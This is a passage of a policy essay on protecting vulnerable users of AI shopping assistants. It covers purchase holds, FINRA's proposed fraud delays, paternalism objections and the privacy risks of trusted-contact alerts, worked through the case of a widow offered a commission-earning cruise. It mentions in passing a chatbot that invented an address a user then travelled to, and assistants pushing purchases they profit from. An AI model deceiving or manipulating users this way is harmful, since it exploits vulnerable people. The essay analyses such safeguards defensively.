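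Far more than 0.15% of people are grieving, ill or isolated at any time, so the 2.6% isn't a forecast. If 10% were at risk, two thirds of the flags would be right. But vulnerability comes and goes, so the provider would have to keep checking. If the detector made its mistakes independently each week, within ten weeks it would flag about 40% of the people who were never at risk. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, which would be worse for them.

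The harm from mistaken flags depends on what a flag does. 50,000 mistakes are tolerable if a flag only postpones a paid suggestion, but if it alerts a relative, 50,000 families get a false alarm and learn something private. It seems reasonable to let the software detect an emotional conversation as it happens and hold back advertising, without keeping a record that someone could misuse. The case for using it to decide who may buy what is much weaker.

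An overnight delay on everyone's expensive, final purchases, set by default, would cover every vulnerable user without requiring a list of them. If 2% of the million users made such a purchase through the assistant each month, there would be 20,000 delays a month. That seems acceptable, since nobody would have to be told that a computer had classed them as vulnerable.

In August, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to let firms delay payments for customers of any age by up to ten business days if the firms reasonably believe there is fraud. It also wants to raise the maximum hold for older and impaired customers from 55 business days to 145, or nearly seven months.

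### The objection from paternalism

In *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02*, Yon (2026), an individual investor, told FINRA that he supported protection from fraud but feared "unjustified interference" in its name. *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that the trade group accepted short delays but warned that long ones could lock older people out of their accounts. The group is right to distinguish between them, because seven months is a long time to wait for your own money when the reason is that a firm thinks you have misjudged somebody.

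An overnight hold on an assistant is much easier to defend. The user ends it herself by confirming the purchase again, and nobody judges whether the purchase is wise. The hold also restricts only the assistant, so the widow can still phone the cruise line at 11 p.m. and pay for the cabin. She can also switch off all holds, starting the next day.

Limits on an assistant also restrict people who can't use a phone or a website without it. A woman with severe arthritis and poor sight, for example, would have to wait for things that her neighbour can buy at once. She has a strong claim to set her own limits in advance, without providing a diagnosis or proving that she is competent. The express grant in a power of attorney is a good model because it lets her authorise nearly anything, as long as she does so specifically.

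An overnight delay would still be unfair to some users. It hardly matters when someone is booking a cruise, but it could endanger a woman who needs a taxi to get away from a violent husband, so urgent travel and medical help should be exempt. However, the same exemption would have let Thongbue Wongbandue order a car to the address that the chatbot Big sis Billie had invented.

### Trusted contacts who can't be trusted

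An alert to a trusted contact could catch what caps and holds miss, such as a run of purchases that each look reasonable. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* cites a survey in which 42% of investors said they had authorised a trusted contact. Of those who hadn't, 81% didn't recall anyone asking them to, and 49% said they would be willing. An assistant could ask users to name a trusted contact during setup, and it should work just as well for those who say no.

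Privacy is the main difficulty with alerting a trusted contact. FINRA's January draft would have required firms to notify the contact about any suspected fraud, whatever the customer's age. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, objected to requiring this when nobody had identified any vulnerability. A competent man of 50 may not want his brother to hear that he nearly fell for a scam, and people tell an assistant much more than they tell a broker. An alert could be limited to financial details, such as the fact that holds had stopped three purchases totalling $6,000 in a week, and include nothing from the conversations. The assistant should show the user a sample alert before she names a contact, and tell her whenever it sends one.

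The contact may also be the person exploiting her. AARP (2022), the American organisation for older people, gives 87.5% as the share of older victims who never report exploitation by someone they trusted. A controlling son who received alerts would learn that his mother had tried to book a hotel room on her own. Brokers can leave out a contact only if they suspect him. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, supports FINRA's proposals but wants clearer rules on verifying who the contact is. Verification matters for assistants too, because anyone holding her unlocked phone could name himself as the contact.

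A user could reduce the risk by naming two contacts, who needn't be relatives. Removing a contact should take effect immediately, without notifying that person. Adding one should take a day, and the user should be notified by another route, perhaps by post. These measures would not protect a woman whose son reads all her post, and she may be safer naming no contact at all.

### The cruise again

Under these limits, the widow's assistant could not have brought up the cruise when she talked at 11 p.m. about how long the evenings are. It would have had to wait until the next day, because the provider would have earned $240 from the cruise.

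Suppose the software misjudges the conversation and suggests the cruise anyway, and she agrees. The payment service blocks the purchase because $2,400 is far above the limit in her mandate. To continue, she has to approve this particular purchase on the payment service's own screen, which shows that the assistant suggested it, that the fare is non-refundable and that the provider earns $240. If she approves it, the service holds the payment overnight, and she must approve it again on the same screen in the morning. If by then she has forgotten about the cruise, or no longer sees why she would want to take one in November, she can do nothing and she won't be charged.

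If she says yes again, she goes on the cruise. Her sister isn't told, because one holiday isn't a pattern. She may have paid more because she waited, and she may still have been happier not going.

If she had asked in January to hear about cheaper fares, the assistant could tell her over breakfast, and she might reasonably have switched off the hold for that one trip in case the fare didn't last.

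The accountant booking the $400 cookery weekend gets less protection because the price is below the $500 threshold. She has to approve the purchase only once, without an overnight wait. But the approval screen shows that the provider will make $32 from the booking, and the assistant can't use that screen to tell her how much it has been looking forward to the trip.
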